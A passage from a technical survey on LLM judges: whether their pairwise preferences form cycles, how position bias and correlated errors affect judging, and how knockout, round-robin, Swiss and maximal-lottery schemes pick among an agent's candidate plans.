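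The component counts can't fill this gap. Two rankings that the model always follows can't produce a cycle, because whichever has more weight decides every pair on which they disagree. A cycle requires at least three such rankings, or components that are themselves noisy. The highest counts are also the least certain, because in tests on artificial data the fitting method worked well with up to four components but less well with five. DeepSeek-R1 14B's count of 4.89 on Moral Machine is close to the maximum.

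The better predictions are stronger evidence for the mixture because they are for held-out pairs. However, the researchers compared it only with single-utility models whose noise is the same for every item. A Thurstone model with a separate standard deviation for each item would be a fairer comparison. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish multiple rankings from correlated noise, and that their components need independent confirmation, for instance from the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

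### Larger models and consistent values

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) tested leading models of the time and found strong position bias and poor transitivity. The following year, *Utility Engineering* reported that models' preferences become more consistent as the models become more capable. The 23 models tested chose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly selected triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

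They also fitted a Thurstone model to each language model's choices and used it to predict that language model's choices in comparisons left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate for language models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Larger language models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Simple linear predictors trained on the language models' internal activations recovered the fitted utilities more accurately in larger models. This is evidence that the activations contain information about the utilities, but not that the models use it to choose.

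Chawla and colleagues criticize this approach for treating every inconsistency as noise around one ranking. But their rejection of the strong condition doesn't refute the fitted model, because *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own standard deviation, which allows violations of that condition. Its cycle rate and prediction accuracy both depend on which option the language model favors, not on how often it favors that option, so they are closer to tests of the weak condition.

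The choice of outcomes is a more serious concern. The 500 outcomes range from pet parrots to legal rights for AI, so many pairs differ greatly in importance, and cycles are rare among such options. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most common when it judged closely matched chatbots. A low cycle rate over the 500 outcomes therefore doesn't imply a low rate among three drafts of the same migration plan.

The researchers also combined answers from different orders and framings before testing for cycles. This is a reasonable way to reduce position bias, but it can misrepresent individual choices, as a later experiment on moral principles showed.

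### A test on moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoided sampling error by reading the probability of each answer instead of counting repeated answers. They asked five models which of two short scenarios was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. The researchers took the scenarios from an earlier study and used its severity ratings to sort them into six groups. They presented every comparison in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model, or 60 sets in total. The models answered without reasoning first.

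They tested whether each set fit a single ranking, defined here as weak stochastic transitivity, and whether it fit a mixture of rankings. The last column counts the triples they list as violating weak stochastic transitivity. Each model had 12 sets of 35 triples.

| Model | Sets that fit a single ranking | Sets that fit a mixture | Cyclic triples out of 420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
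| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 14 |

In total, 36 of the 60 sets fit a single ranking, whereas only about 0.24% would have if the models had chosen at random. One cycle among a set's 35 triples is enough for it to fail, which makes these results look much less consistent than those in *Utility Engineering*. Only 39 of the 2,100 triples (1.9%) violated the weak condition, and GPT-5.2's rate was 0.5%. However, only eight of the 36 sets that fit a ranking had a probability of 90% or more for every verdict, and six of those were GPT-5.2's.

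The mixture model did worse. It fit 13 of the 60 sets, all of which also fit a single ranking, so it didn't explain any of the 24 sets with cycles. This is evidence against the theory that cycles come from several rankings, but it isn't conclusive. The mixture test allows almost no deviation, so a decisive model can easily fail it. For example, a model fails if it chooses A over B with probability 0.99, B over C with 0.99 and A over C with 0.95. The probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A then add up to 2.03, and a mixture allows at most 2. Si shows that with seven options, a chooser can satisfy the strong condition and still not fit any mixture. A set with a cycle may also have failed because of comparisons outside the cycle.

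Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the list of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. Position bias could therefore have caused many of the cycles, but probably not all of them. GPT-5.2's only cycle involved someone interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy insulting a woman's appearance, and a former general vowing never to buy American products. As listed, this cycle ran the same way in both presentation orders. A constant position term can't produce this, because the utilities cancel around the loop and what remains of the log-odds changes sign when every pair is reversed. DeepSeek V3.2 formed the same cycle in both orders, so these two cases are the best candidates here for a stable cycle.

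When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the inconsistencies largely disappeared. Four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a mixture, and their rankings were almost identical, with violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad. But for three of the four, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets, a discrepancy the researchers call an aggregation artifact. The exception was GPT-5.2, whose average ranking appeared in one set in both orders.

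Averaging can also create a cycle where there was none. One of their examples combines two choosers:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Chooser 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Chooser 1 ranks the options A, B, C and chooser 2 ranks them B, C, A, but on average they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Averaging can only favor the mixture model, because an average of mixtures is always a mixture. Pooled data therefore make the mixture model look better than it is for any one prompt, and Chawla and colleagues fitted theirs to pooled data.

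### Judging quality

Few of these results are about judging quality. Song and colleagues studied gambles, while *Utility Engineering* and Wasson and colleagues studied values. An agent's judge instead compares plans, and one migration plan may really be better than another. The plans are also usually much more alike than a pet parrot and a change in the law. The questions about cities and half-lives have right answers, but they test recall of facts rather than the ability to weigh a plan's strengths and weaknesses.

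The evidence for several rankings is weakest on the joke task, which is the most like judging. The mixture model found more than one component in five of the seven language models on that task, but it predicted hidden comparisons little or no better than a single utility did.

The experiment with GPT-4-Turbo on chatbot answers measured judging directly. Its cycles violate the weak condition, because they come from probabilities averaged over both orders. Without the band for ties, they were about as rare as the cycles among moral principles. The averaging rules out a constant position term as the cause, but a term that varies from pair to pair could still produce cycles. So could small differences between runs, which could move an average near one half to either side. These results are consistent with a judge that mostly follows one ranking for each instruction, with occasional unexplained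 exceptions.

A developer could investigate those exceptions by taking sets of three draft plans from an agent's past runs and having the judge compare each pair 200 times, half in each order, at the agent's usual temperature. At that sample size, a true frequency of 60% is nearly three standard errors above one half. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each clearly more than half the time, a single utility with symmetric noise and a constant position term can't explain the result. If the three frequencies also add up to clearly more than 200%, a mixture of rankings can't explain it either, and a stable cycle is the most likely explanation.

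## What a tournament selects when its judge is noisy or cyclic

A developer can call a judge hundreds of times to learn whether its preferences form a cycle, but an agent that has to act usually makes only a few calls per pair of plans. The tournament format then determines how often a random error eliminates the best plan, and which plan wins if the verdicts form a cycle.

### Four formats

In a knockout, the judge compares plans in pairs, the losers drop out, and the winners go on to the next round until one plan remains. Each match eliminates one plan, so n plans need n − 1 matches. If n isn't a power of two, some plans get a bye, advancing without a match. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) uses this format to grade answers, pairing them at random in each round. Judging every match in both orders doubles the number of judge calls.

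In a sequential challenge, the scaffold compares the first two plans, keeps the winner as the incumbent, and compares it with the next plan until none are left. This also takes n − 1 matches, but a plan that enters early has to win many more matches to be chosen than one that enters late.

A round robin of n plans takes n(n − 1)/2 matches, one for each pair, and the scaffold then converts the results into scores. *Joint Consistency* (2026) lists the usual methods. Copeland's rule counts wins and losses, Elo updates the ratings after each match, and the Bradley-Terry model fits one score per plan to all the results. If every pair meets equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank the plans in the same order as their win totals, because the fit matches each plan's expected number of wins to its actual number, and a higher score always means more expected wins.

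In the Swiss format, every plan plays in every round against a plan with a similar record. With r rounds, this takes nr/2 matches. Xu and colleagues similarly match a new chatbot with opponents near its current rating.

Suppose one of 16 plans is best and wins each of its matches with probability 0.8. The table shows how often it wins the tournament if the scaffold calls the judge once per match. The round-robin figure is approximate and assumes the other 15 plans are equally good.

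| Format | Matches for 16 plans | Best plan wins |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 15 | 41% |
| Sequential challenge, random order | 15 | 24% |
| Swiss, four rounds | 32 | 41% |
| Round robin, most wins | 120 | about 75% |

In the knockout, the best plan has to win four matches in a row, so its chance of winning the tournament is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In the sequential challenge, its chance is 80% if it enters last but only 3.5% if it enters first. The Swiss format does no better than the knockout because only one of the 16 plans can win all four of its matches, and the best plan has to do so to win. The 17 extra matches help rank the other plans. More rounds would give the best plan a chance to recover from a loss.

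*Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) conjectures that, when pairs are random, a balanced bracket gives the best player the highest chance of winning and a format with one match per round gives the lowest. In the example, drawing two of the remaining plans at random for each match gives the best plan a 37% chance. The sequential challenge does worse because the current winner has to play every remaining match.

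### Repeating each match

A scaffold can reduce random errors by calling the judge several times per match and taking the majority verdict. If the calls are independent, a majority of five picks the best plan with probability

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.942.

The best plan then wins the knockout 79% of the time (0.942⁴ ≈ 0.79). This takes 75 calls, fewer than the round robin's 120. With seven calls per match, or 105 in total, the best plan wins 87% of the time. An odd number of calls can't be split equally between the two presentation orders, but if the judge has no position bias, six calls with a coin toss to break 3–3 ties are exactly as accurate as five.

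An agent may not need the best plan, only one that works. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analyze a knockout among N drafts with K calls per match. They prove that

P(wrong final answer) ≤ (1 − g)ᴺ + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · e^(−2K(p − ½)²).

Here g is the chance that a draft is correct, and p is the judge's lowest chance of picking a correct draft over an incorrect one. The term (1 − g)ᴺ is the chance that no draft is correct, and the other term bounds the chance that the judge eliminates a correct one. The bound falls toward zero as N and K grow if p is above one half.

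They also prove that more drafts alone are enough, even with a fixed number of calls per match. If a share s of the drafts in one round is correct and the judge picks correctly with probability q, the share in the next round is at least

s + (2q − 1)(s − s²).

With s = 0.3 and q = 0.8, four rounds raise the share of correct drafts from 30% to 84%. A knockout among 16 such drafts, with one call per match, therefore picks a correct draft 84% of the time, about twice as often as it would find a single best plan.

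In the experiments, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B shared the drafting and judging. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 45% with one draft to 55% with 64. The gain was larger, from 55% to 80%, on questions with both correct and incorrect drafts where the judge usually favored the correct ones. A round robin among the same drafts did about as well as the knockout, and four or five opponents per draft worked about as well as all 15.

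The scoring method also made little difference in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, where Hu, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2-72B choose among ten of its own answers to each question on five benchmarks. Elo, Bradley-Terry scores and a sorting procedure based on pairwise verdicts averaged between 53.6% and 53.9%. Deleting verdicts until no cycles remained, much as Liu and colleagues did, raised the average to 55.0%.

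### Errors that repeated calls share

The calculation for a majority of five assumes that each call has an independent 0.8 chance of being right. Suppose instead that the judge is right every time on 80% of pairs and wrong every time on the other 20%, perhaps because it favors the longer plan. A single call is still right 80% of the time, but four more calls on the same pair give the same answer. If the pairs it gets wrong turn up at random in the bracket, the best plan wins the knockout 41% of the time, however many calls the scaffold makes per pair.

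Real judges are closer to this case than to independence. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled each judge repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 and measured the correlation ρ between its errors. ρ is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judge is always right or always wrong on a given pair. ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one call and 48.2% with five.

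To predict such results, Yang and colleagues let the judge's chance of being right vary from pair to pair, drawing it from a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the average accuracy and s = 1/ρ − 1. This model predicted the accuracy of majority votes to within 0.02, while assuming independent votes typically gave errors of 0.08 to 0.09. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, a majority of five is right 80.7% of the time and the best plan wins the knockout 42% of the time, compared with 94.2% and 79% if the votes were independent.

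Repeating a call to the same judge is even less useful at low temperature. Chen and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.1 and found that after two calls per match, one in each order, further calls to a single judge added almost nothing.

Errors can also be correlated across matches. If the best plan is the shortest and the judge favors longer plans, the bias hurts the best plan in every round. In the extreme case, the judge is right about the best plan in all of its matches or in none. That plan then wins 80% of knockouts, averaged over many requests, but repeating the tournament for any one request won't help.

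Calling several different models helps less than it might seem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation φ, the panel carries as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the judges had been independent, and the best single judge did equally well. On a test of pairwise preferences the nine judges were worth 2.0. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a higher figure, 3.5 out of ten, for open-weight judges, and finds that differences in model family, prompt style and training don't eliminate the shared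 errors.

### The bye and the top cycle

Now suppose the judge makes no random errors but always picks A over B, B over C and C over A. A knockout between three plans gives one of them a bye.

| Bye | First match | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B | A |
| B | C beats A | B beats C | B |
| C | A beats B | C beats A | C |

When the judge's preferences among three plans form a cycle, the plan with the bye always wins, because the only plan that would beat it loses the first match. In a sequential challenge, the last plan to enter has the bye. Random errors weaken this effect, but if each verdict follows the cycle 90% of the time, the plan with the bye still wins 82% of the time.

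With more plans, the possible winners depend on the top cycle, the smallest group of plans whose members each beat every plan outside the group. If one plan beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), it is the only member. In the three-plan example, all three plans are members.

If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, a knockout winner must come from the top cycle. At least one member of the top cycle starts in the bracket. A member beats any outsider it meets, and when two members meet, one of them advances. Every round therefore leaves at least one member in the bracket, so the winner is a member. The argument holds for any bracket, with or without byes, and for the sequential challenge.

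In a sequential challenge, every member of the top cycle can win under some order of entry. The members can always form a loop in which each beats the next. The scaffold enters the outsiders first, then goes backward around the loop, so that each new member beats the incumbent, and ends with the intended winner. Balanced brackets are slightly more restrictive. With four plans, at most three can be made to win by changing the seeding, but *Voting Profiles Admitting All Candidates as Knockout Winners* (2024) shows that with 8, 16 or any higher power of two, some sets of verdicts let every candidate win.

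Being in the top cycle is a weak guarantee of a plan's quality. Suppose B beats A and D, C beats B and D, A beats C, and D beats only A. All four plans are in the top cycle. If they enter a sequential challenge in the order B, C, A, D, then C beats B, A beats C, and D beats A. The agent carries out D, even though B beats both D and A, the only plan that D beats. In a balanced knockout among 16 plans, the winner is certain to beat only four others and could lose to the remaining 11. However, Iglesias, Ince and Loh point out in *Computing with voting trees* (2012) that some candidate always beats at least half of the others.

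The top cycle can also be large. It included every player in 72% of the tournaments that *Maps of Tournaments* (2026) examined, and only one player in 12.5%. Those tournaments didn't use language-model judges, whose verdicts are usually less cyclic. When GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem, Hu and colleagues found a cycle in 64% of cases on a programming benchmark and 38% on a mathematics benchmark. Coin tosses would have produced one almost every time. These figures count cycles anywhere among the ten answers, and a cycle among weak answers can't affect the winner if another answer beats every answer in the cycle.

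A knockout can't reveal whether the judge's preferences contain a cycle. Every plan except the winner loses exactly once, and no plan loses to one that has already been eliminated, so the verdicts always fit a ranking. Alqithami (2026) shows in *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* that if A beats B and B beats C, the top cycle is A alone when A also beats C, but all three plans when C beats A. If the scaffold gives A the bye, B eliminates C before A plays, so A and C are never compared.

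### Protecting the incumbent

Position bias can decide a sequential challenge if the scaffold always puts the incumbent in the same place in the prompt. Suppose three plans are equally good and the judge adds 2.35 to the log-odds of whichever plan it reads first. If the incumbent always comes first, it survives each match with probability 0.91, so the plan that starts as incumbent wins both its matches 83% of the time. With an unbiased judge, it would win both 25% of the time. If the challenger always comes first instead, the last plan to enter wins 91% of the time.

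At temperature zero, a judge that favors the incumbent replaces it only when the challenger is better by more than the position term, so the final plan is never worse than the best one by more than that amount. If the judge favors the challenger, a slightly worse plan can replace the incumbent in every match, and the losses add up. With a position term of 0.6 and 16 plans, each 0.5 worse than the one before, the agent ends up with the last plan, which is 7.5 below the best.

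A knockout has the same problem if the scaffold lists the plan from the higher bracket slot first, because the plan in the top slot then comes first in all its matches. With 16 equally good plans and a position term of 2.35, that plan wins the tournament 69% of the time instead of 6%. Randomizing the order within each match removes this advantage in both formats.

### How a cyclic judge violates option-set independence

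A round robin gives each plan a single score, so it ranks any fixed set of plans completely and transitively, even if the judge's preferences are cyclic. The inconsistency appears only when the set changes, because adding or removing a plan can reverse the order of two others.

Suppose the judge picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.6, and C over A with probability 0.6. A plan's expected number of wins is the sum of its probabilities of beating each of the other plans in the set.

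| Plans drafted | Expected win totals | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A 1.3, C 1.0, B 0.7 | A |
| A and C | C 0.6, A 0.4 | C |
| B and C | B 0.6, C 0.4 | B |
| A and B | A 0.9, B 0.1 | A |

When the model drafts all three plans, A ranks first and B last. But if the model doesn't draft B, the agent chooses C over A, because most of A's total comes from beating B. The choice between A and C therefore depends on whether B is an option, which violates option-set independence.

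Fitting scores with a Bradley-Terry model doesn't avoid the problem. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that forcing incompatible preferences into such a model can distort rankings. Fitted to this example, the model predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, but C beats A 60% of the time.

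In a knockout with a random bye, removing B also reverses the order of A and C. With all three plans, A wins 47% of the time, C 35% and B 17%. Without B, C beats A 60% of the time.

Switching to another rule for picking a single winner can't fix this if the rule follows the judge's preference whenever there are only two plans. Whichever plan the rule picks from a cycle of three, one of the other two beats it. If the third plan is removed, the rule has to switch to the one that beats its original choice. An agent with a cyclic judge will therefore violate option-set independence on some set of plans, unless its scaffold sometimes ignores the judge's preference between two plans.

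By contrast, a noisy maximizer with the same noise on every pair keeps the same expected ranking when other plans are removed. If A has a higher utility than B, the judge picks A over B more than half the time, and A beats any other plan at least as often as B does. A therefore has more expected wins than B, whichever other plans the scaffold removes. *Random Knockout Tournaments* proves a similar result for knockouts, where a stronger player is at least as likely to win as a weaker one if each player has a single strength. Individual runs still vary, so a reversal is evidence of a cycle only if it persists over many repetitions.

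Unequal noise can produce a lasting reversal without a cycle. The earlier judge with one utility per plan, whose judgment of C varies widely, gives expected win totals of 1.63 for A, 0.80 for C and 0.57 for B. C finishes above B because it sometimes beats A, but if the scaffold removes A, B beats C 57% of the time. A knockout with enough independent calls per match would always choose the highest-utility plan available. So if a round robin fails option-set independence, that is weaker evidence of a cyclic judge than if such a knockout fails it.

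### Sets of winners

A scaffold can also return a set of winners instead of forcing the verdicts into a ranking. One such set is the top cycle, and a stricter one is the uncovered set, which excludes a plan if another plan beats both it and everything it beats. In the four-plan example, this removes D and keeps A, B and C. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) explains that, for any other option, each member of the uncovered set either beats it or beats something that beats it.

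Both sets contain only the Condorcet winner when there is one. When the top options beat one another in a cycle instead, the sets contain several options and may be too large to be useful. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) reports that both sets almost never exclude anything when there are many options and the results are random.

In *Principled Zero-shot Ranking Agents with Tournament Graphs*, Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela use a related idea to rank documents for search. Their program puts documents that form a cycle into a tied tier. It also infers some orderings from earlier comparisons, so it needs about a seventh as many tokens as pairwise methods of nearly the same quality. But an agent with three tied plans still has to carry out one of them, unless it asks the engineer to choose.

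### Lotteries over winners

A maximal lottery deals with cycles by choosing at random, with probabilities that no opponent can exploit. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. For each pair, let

M(i, j) = 2P(i over j) − 1,

which is positive if the judge favors i. A maximal lottery gives each plan i a probability pᵢ such that, for every plan j,

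Σᵢ pᵢ M(i, j) ≥ 0.

A plan drawn from the lottery therefore beats any fixed opponent at least half the time, counting a match against itself as half a win. Such a lottery always exists, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds one quickly. If one plan is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability.

In a three-plan cycle, the lottery chooses each plan with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the example with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the margins are 0.8 between A and B and 0.2 for the other two pairs. The lottery therefore chooses C with probability two thirds, and A and B with probability one sixth each. The round robin ranked A first on the same verdicts, mainly because of A's large win over B.

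The lottery also depends on which plans are available. Removing B makes C certain to win, and removing A makes B certain to win, although B had been much less likely to win than C. But removing a plan that has no chance of winning leaves the lottery unchanged, because the removal only drops a condition that the lottery already met.

Near-copies of a plan don't distort a maximal lottery's result either, which matters for an agent that may draft the same idea several times. Chen and colleagues give an example in which A, the only correct answer, beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. If C makes up 60% of the drafts and A and B 20% each, B has an average win rate of 0.72 and A only 0.58, so choosing by average win rate would pick a wrong answer over the correct one that usually beats it. A maximal lottery chooses A however many copies there are.

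Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found that maximal lotteries can change sharply when the mix of comparisons changes. On votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, the maximal lottery put all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse with users of some languages. Their alternative, a robust lottery, maximizes the lowest win rate across the language groups, and divided the probability among four models.

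### PROSPER and several criteria at once

A judge that weighs several criteria can form cycles even if it ranks the options consistently on each one. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-14B compare answers to 100 prompts, using either a whole checklist at once or one checklist item at a time. Prompts with a cycle and prompts without a Condorcet winner both became common when there were many answers. Judging one item at a time made both less common but did not eliminate them.

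With one criterion, a maximal lottery, which they call a von Neumann winner, is a natural target for training a model. With several criteria, they start from a Blackwell winner. This is the distribution over answers with the highest guaranteed win rate when an adversary chooses both the opponent and the criterion:

max over π, min over k and π′, of Pᵏ(π beats π′).

Here π is the model's distribution over answers, π′ is the opponent's, and Pᵏ is the win rate on criterion k.

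This target is hard to train for. With one criterion, a model can approach the solution by playing against itself, because a theorem shows that it doesn't matter which side moves first. The theorem fails when the adversary also chooses the criterion. An unrestricted adversary could also make every model look bad, so Zhang and colleagues penalize opponents that move far from a reference model. With this penalty, the worst opponent has an explicit formula, so their algorithm, PROSPER, needs to train only one model. At each step, PROSPER finds the criterion on which the model does worst for each prompt and improves the model on that criterion.

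They trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and tested the results on two chatbot benchmarks, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum of checklist scores | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one overall verdict | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, separate criteria | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

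Separate criteria did better than a single overall verdict on Arena-Hard but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. PROSPER changes the model that writes the answers, so it doesn't give a scaffold a way to choose among three finished plans. A scaffold could instead compute a maximal lottery from three estimated win probabilities, but the agent would then sometimes carry out a plan that the judge usually ranks below another.

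## Tournament selection in working systems

Most published scaffolds use simpler rules than a maximal lottery: they run a knockout, count wins in a partial round robin, update Elo ratings, or show the judge every option in one prompt. Researchers report large gains over a single attempt for several of these scaffolds, but most of the evidence concerns finished answers, programs and completed runs, not plans that an agent has yet to carry out. Few researchers have checked whether order effects or cycles changed their system's final choice.

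### Programs for an informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics is a programming contest for secondary school students. In 2025 it had six problems, each worth 100 points and divided into subtasks, and contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached a gold-medal score under the same limit with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Their scaffold, GenCluster, has four steps for each subtask:

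1. The model writes 5,000 programs, and the scaffold discards any that don't compile.
2. The scaffold runs the rest on 100 test inputs and groups programs that give identical outputs.
3. The program with the longest reasoning represents its group in ten matches against randomly chosen groups. The model judges each match, and each program comes first in about half of its matches.
4. The scaffold ranks the groups by wins and submits programs from the top groups in turn.

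The researchers compared this with other ways to choose which programs to submit.

| Rule for choosing programs | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no groups | 277.36 |
| Largest groups | 299.87 |
| Random, no groups | 300.10 |
| Groups whose outputs agree with the majority | 314.22 |
| Tournament wins, with a random program representing each group | 406.49 |
| Average score from the judge during matches | 441.11 |
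| Tournament wins | 446.75 |

The tournament scored more than 130 points above the majority vote. Majority voting works poorly on problems this hard because most of the programs are wrong. Under the second-best rule, the judge rates both programs in the same prompt, so it isn't pointwise scoring. That rule finished within six points of the win count, a difference that may be chance because the top score comes from a single run.

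Ten matches give only a rough ranking. If one group beats 80% of its opponents and another beats 70%, the weaker group finishes with more wins about 22% of the time. However, playing more than ten matches hardly raised the score, which Samadi and colleagues suggest may reflect the limits of the judge.

GenCluster can tolerate some ranking errors because it is allowed 50 submissions per problem and receives the official score of each. The best program was in the top 50 groups on 35 of 39 subtasks. An agent moving a database gets one attempt, so its success depends on how often the tournament ranks the right plan first, which is much harder than placing it in the top 50. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that, on the same contest, the programs a language model picked as best scored far below those picked by official score.

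Samadi and colleagues don't report repeating matches in the opposite order or counting cycles, so their results don't show whether order effects or cycles changed the submissions.

### Votes over separate aspects

Guan and Du run a knockout tournament among eight solutions, with five judges voting on each match. Each judge compares the two solutions on one aspect, such as logical soundness, domain knowledge or calculation mistakes. The solution with more votes advances, and a coin toss settles a tie. Each judge compares every pair in both presentation orders, so the seven matches take 70 judge calls.

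To test whether the aspects matter, Guan and Du replaced them with five separate answers to the general question of which solution is better, using the same number of calls. The table also includes a majority vote, which picks the most common of the eight answers without a judge.

| Task | GPT-5.2, majority vote | GPT-5.2, general judge | GPT-5.2, aspects | Gemini 3.1 Pro, majority vote | Gemini 3.1 Pro, general judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro, aspects |
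|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 66.00% | 69.33% | 82.67% | 96.67% | 95.33% | 98.00% |
| HMMT mathematics | 26.88% | 31.18% | 39.78% | 50.54% | 49.46% | 54.84% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.00% | 11.00% | 15.00% | 48.00% | 43.33% | 49.67% |
| Legal chess move | 52.67% | 61.67% | 70.00% | 99.00% | 96.67% | 98.67% |
| Best chess move, in pawns | 1.866 | 1.519 | 1.982 | 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.166 |

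The named models wrote the solutions, and smaller models from the same companies judged them. A chess engine scored the moves in the last row, where a higher score is better.

The aspects beat the general judge in all ten comparisons. The general judge beat the majority vote in only four, so a tournament isn't reliably better than counting answers. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) similarly reports that a judge that scores answers separately added almost nothing to a majority vote when it was free to choose any answer. The same judge became the best selector in the study when the scaffold let it overrule other signals only with supporting evidence.

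Guan and Du attribute the gain to the variety of the aspects, since five answers to the same question tend to share errors. Going from one general vote to five added at most 3.2 percentage points on the tasks with right answers. But the aspect prompts also give more specific instructions, which could make each vote more accurate. Testing five votes on the best single aspect would help separate these explanations. Accuracy did rise as the researchers added aspects, which favors variety as the explanation.

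They also tested the same aspects without comparisons, by having each judge approve or reject one solution at a time. With GPT-5.2, the tournament was 2.3 to 8 points more accurate than counting approvals on the four tasks that have correct answers, but the tournament can need about four times as many input tokens. *V₁* (2026) similarly finds that a tournament with extra comparisons for close pairs beats scoring answers one at a time.

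Better selection can't help if every candidate is wrong. When GPT-5.2 wrote 16 solutions to each HMMT problem, all 16 were wrong on 57% of the problems. The tournament passed over a correct solution on only 1.1% of the problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, it passed over a correct answer on about 13% of questions.

The criteria can change the result even when the candidates stay the same. Guan and Du added a judge that favored aggressive chess and gave it three votes. The scaffold then chose a check or a capture in 36% more positions with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42% more with GPT-5.2.

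### Cycles among consistent aspects

A vote over aspects can form a cycle even if every judge has a perfectly transitive ranking. In the database example, suppose two judges consider safety and ease of reversal, two consider cost and staff time, and one considers speed:

| Aspects | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Safety, ease of reversal | A, B, C |
| Cost, staff time | B, C, A |
| Speed | C, A, B |

Plan A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. These results form a Condorcet cycle, with aspects in place of voters.

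Guan and Du measured transitivity separately for each aspect and found that it held for 89% to 98% of sets of three solutions. They don't report it for the combined vote, which decides the matches. If five judges each ranked three solutions independently and at random, their majority vote would form a cycle about 7% of the time. Real aspects probably agree more than random rankings would, especially when one solution is plainly wrong, and the other judges can outvote a judge whose verdicts form a cycle. The combined vote could therefore be more or less transitive than the separate aspects.

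For 300 of GPT-5.2's chess problems, the researchers ran all 28 matches among the eight solutions, which gave them nearly everything they needed to count these cycles. Choosing the solution with the most wins in this round robin gave 75.67% accuracy, compared with 70% for the knockout and a maximum possible of 80%. If the votes stayed the same and one solution beat all the others, both formats would choose it. The round robin was right on 17 more problems, so on at least that many, some votes changed or tied, or no solution beat all the others. Cycles may therefore have affected which solution was chosen, but the accuracy figures can't distinguish cycles from changed or tied votes.

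Redrawing the bracket also changed some results. Over five random brackets, accuracy on HMMT varied by 4.3 percentage points, or four of the 93 problems, for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chosen solution must have changed on at least four problems, and may have changed on more without affecting accuracy. On the other tasks with right answers, accuracy varied by 1 to 3.3 points.

Guan and Du measured position bias before combining the verdicts from the two orders. GPT-5-mini picked the first solution in 35% of HMMT comparisons when GPT-5.2 had written the solutions, but in 68% when the small model Qwen3-8B had written them. The judge and the math problems were the same, so even the direction of the bias depended on which model had written the solutions. They don't report how many verdicts flipped when the order was swapped, or how many matches were decided by a coin toss.

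### Research hypotheses in Co-Scientist

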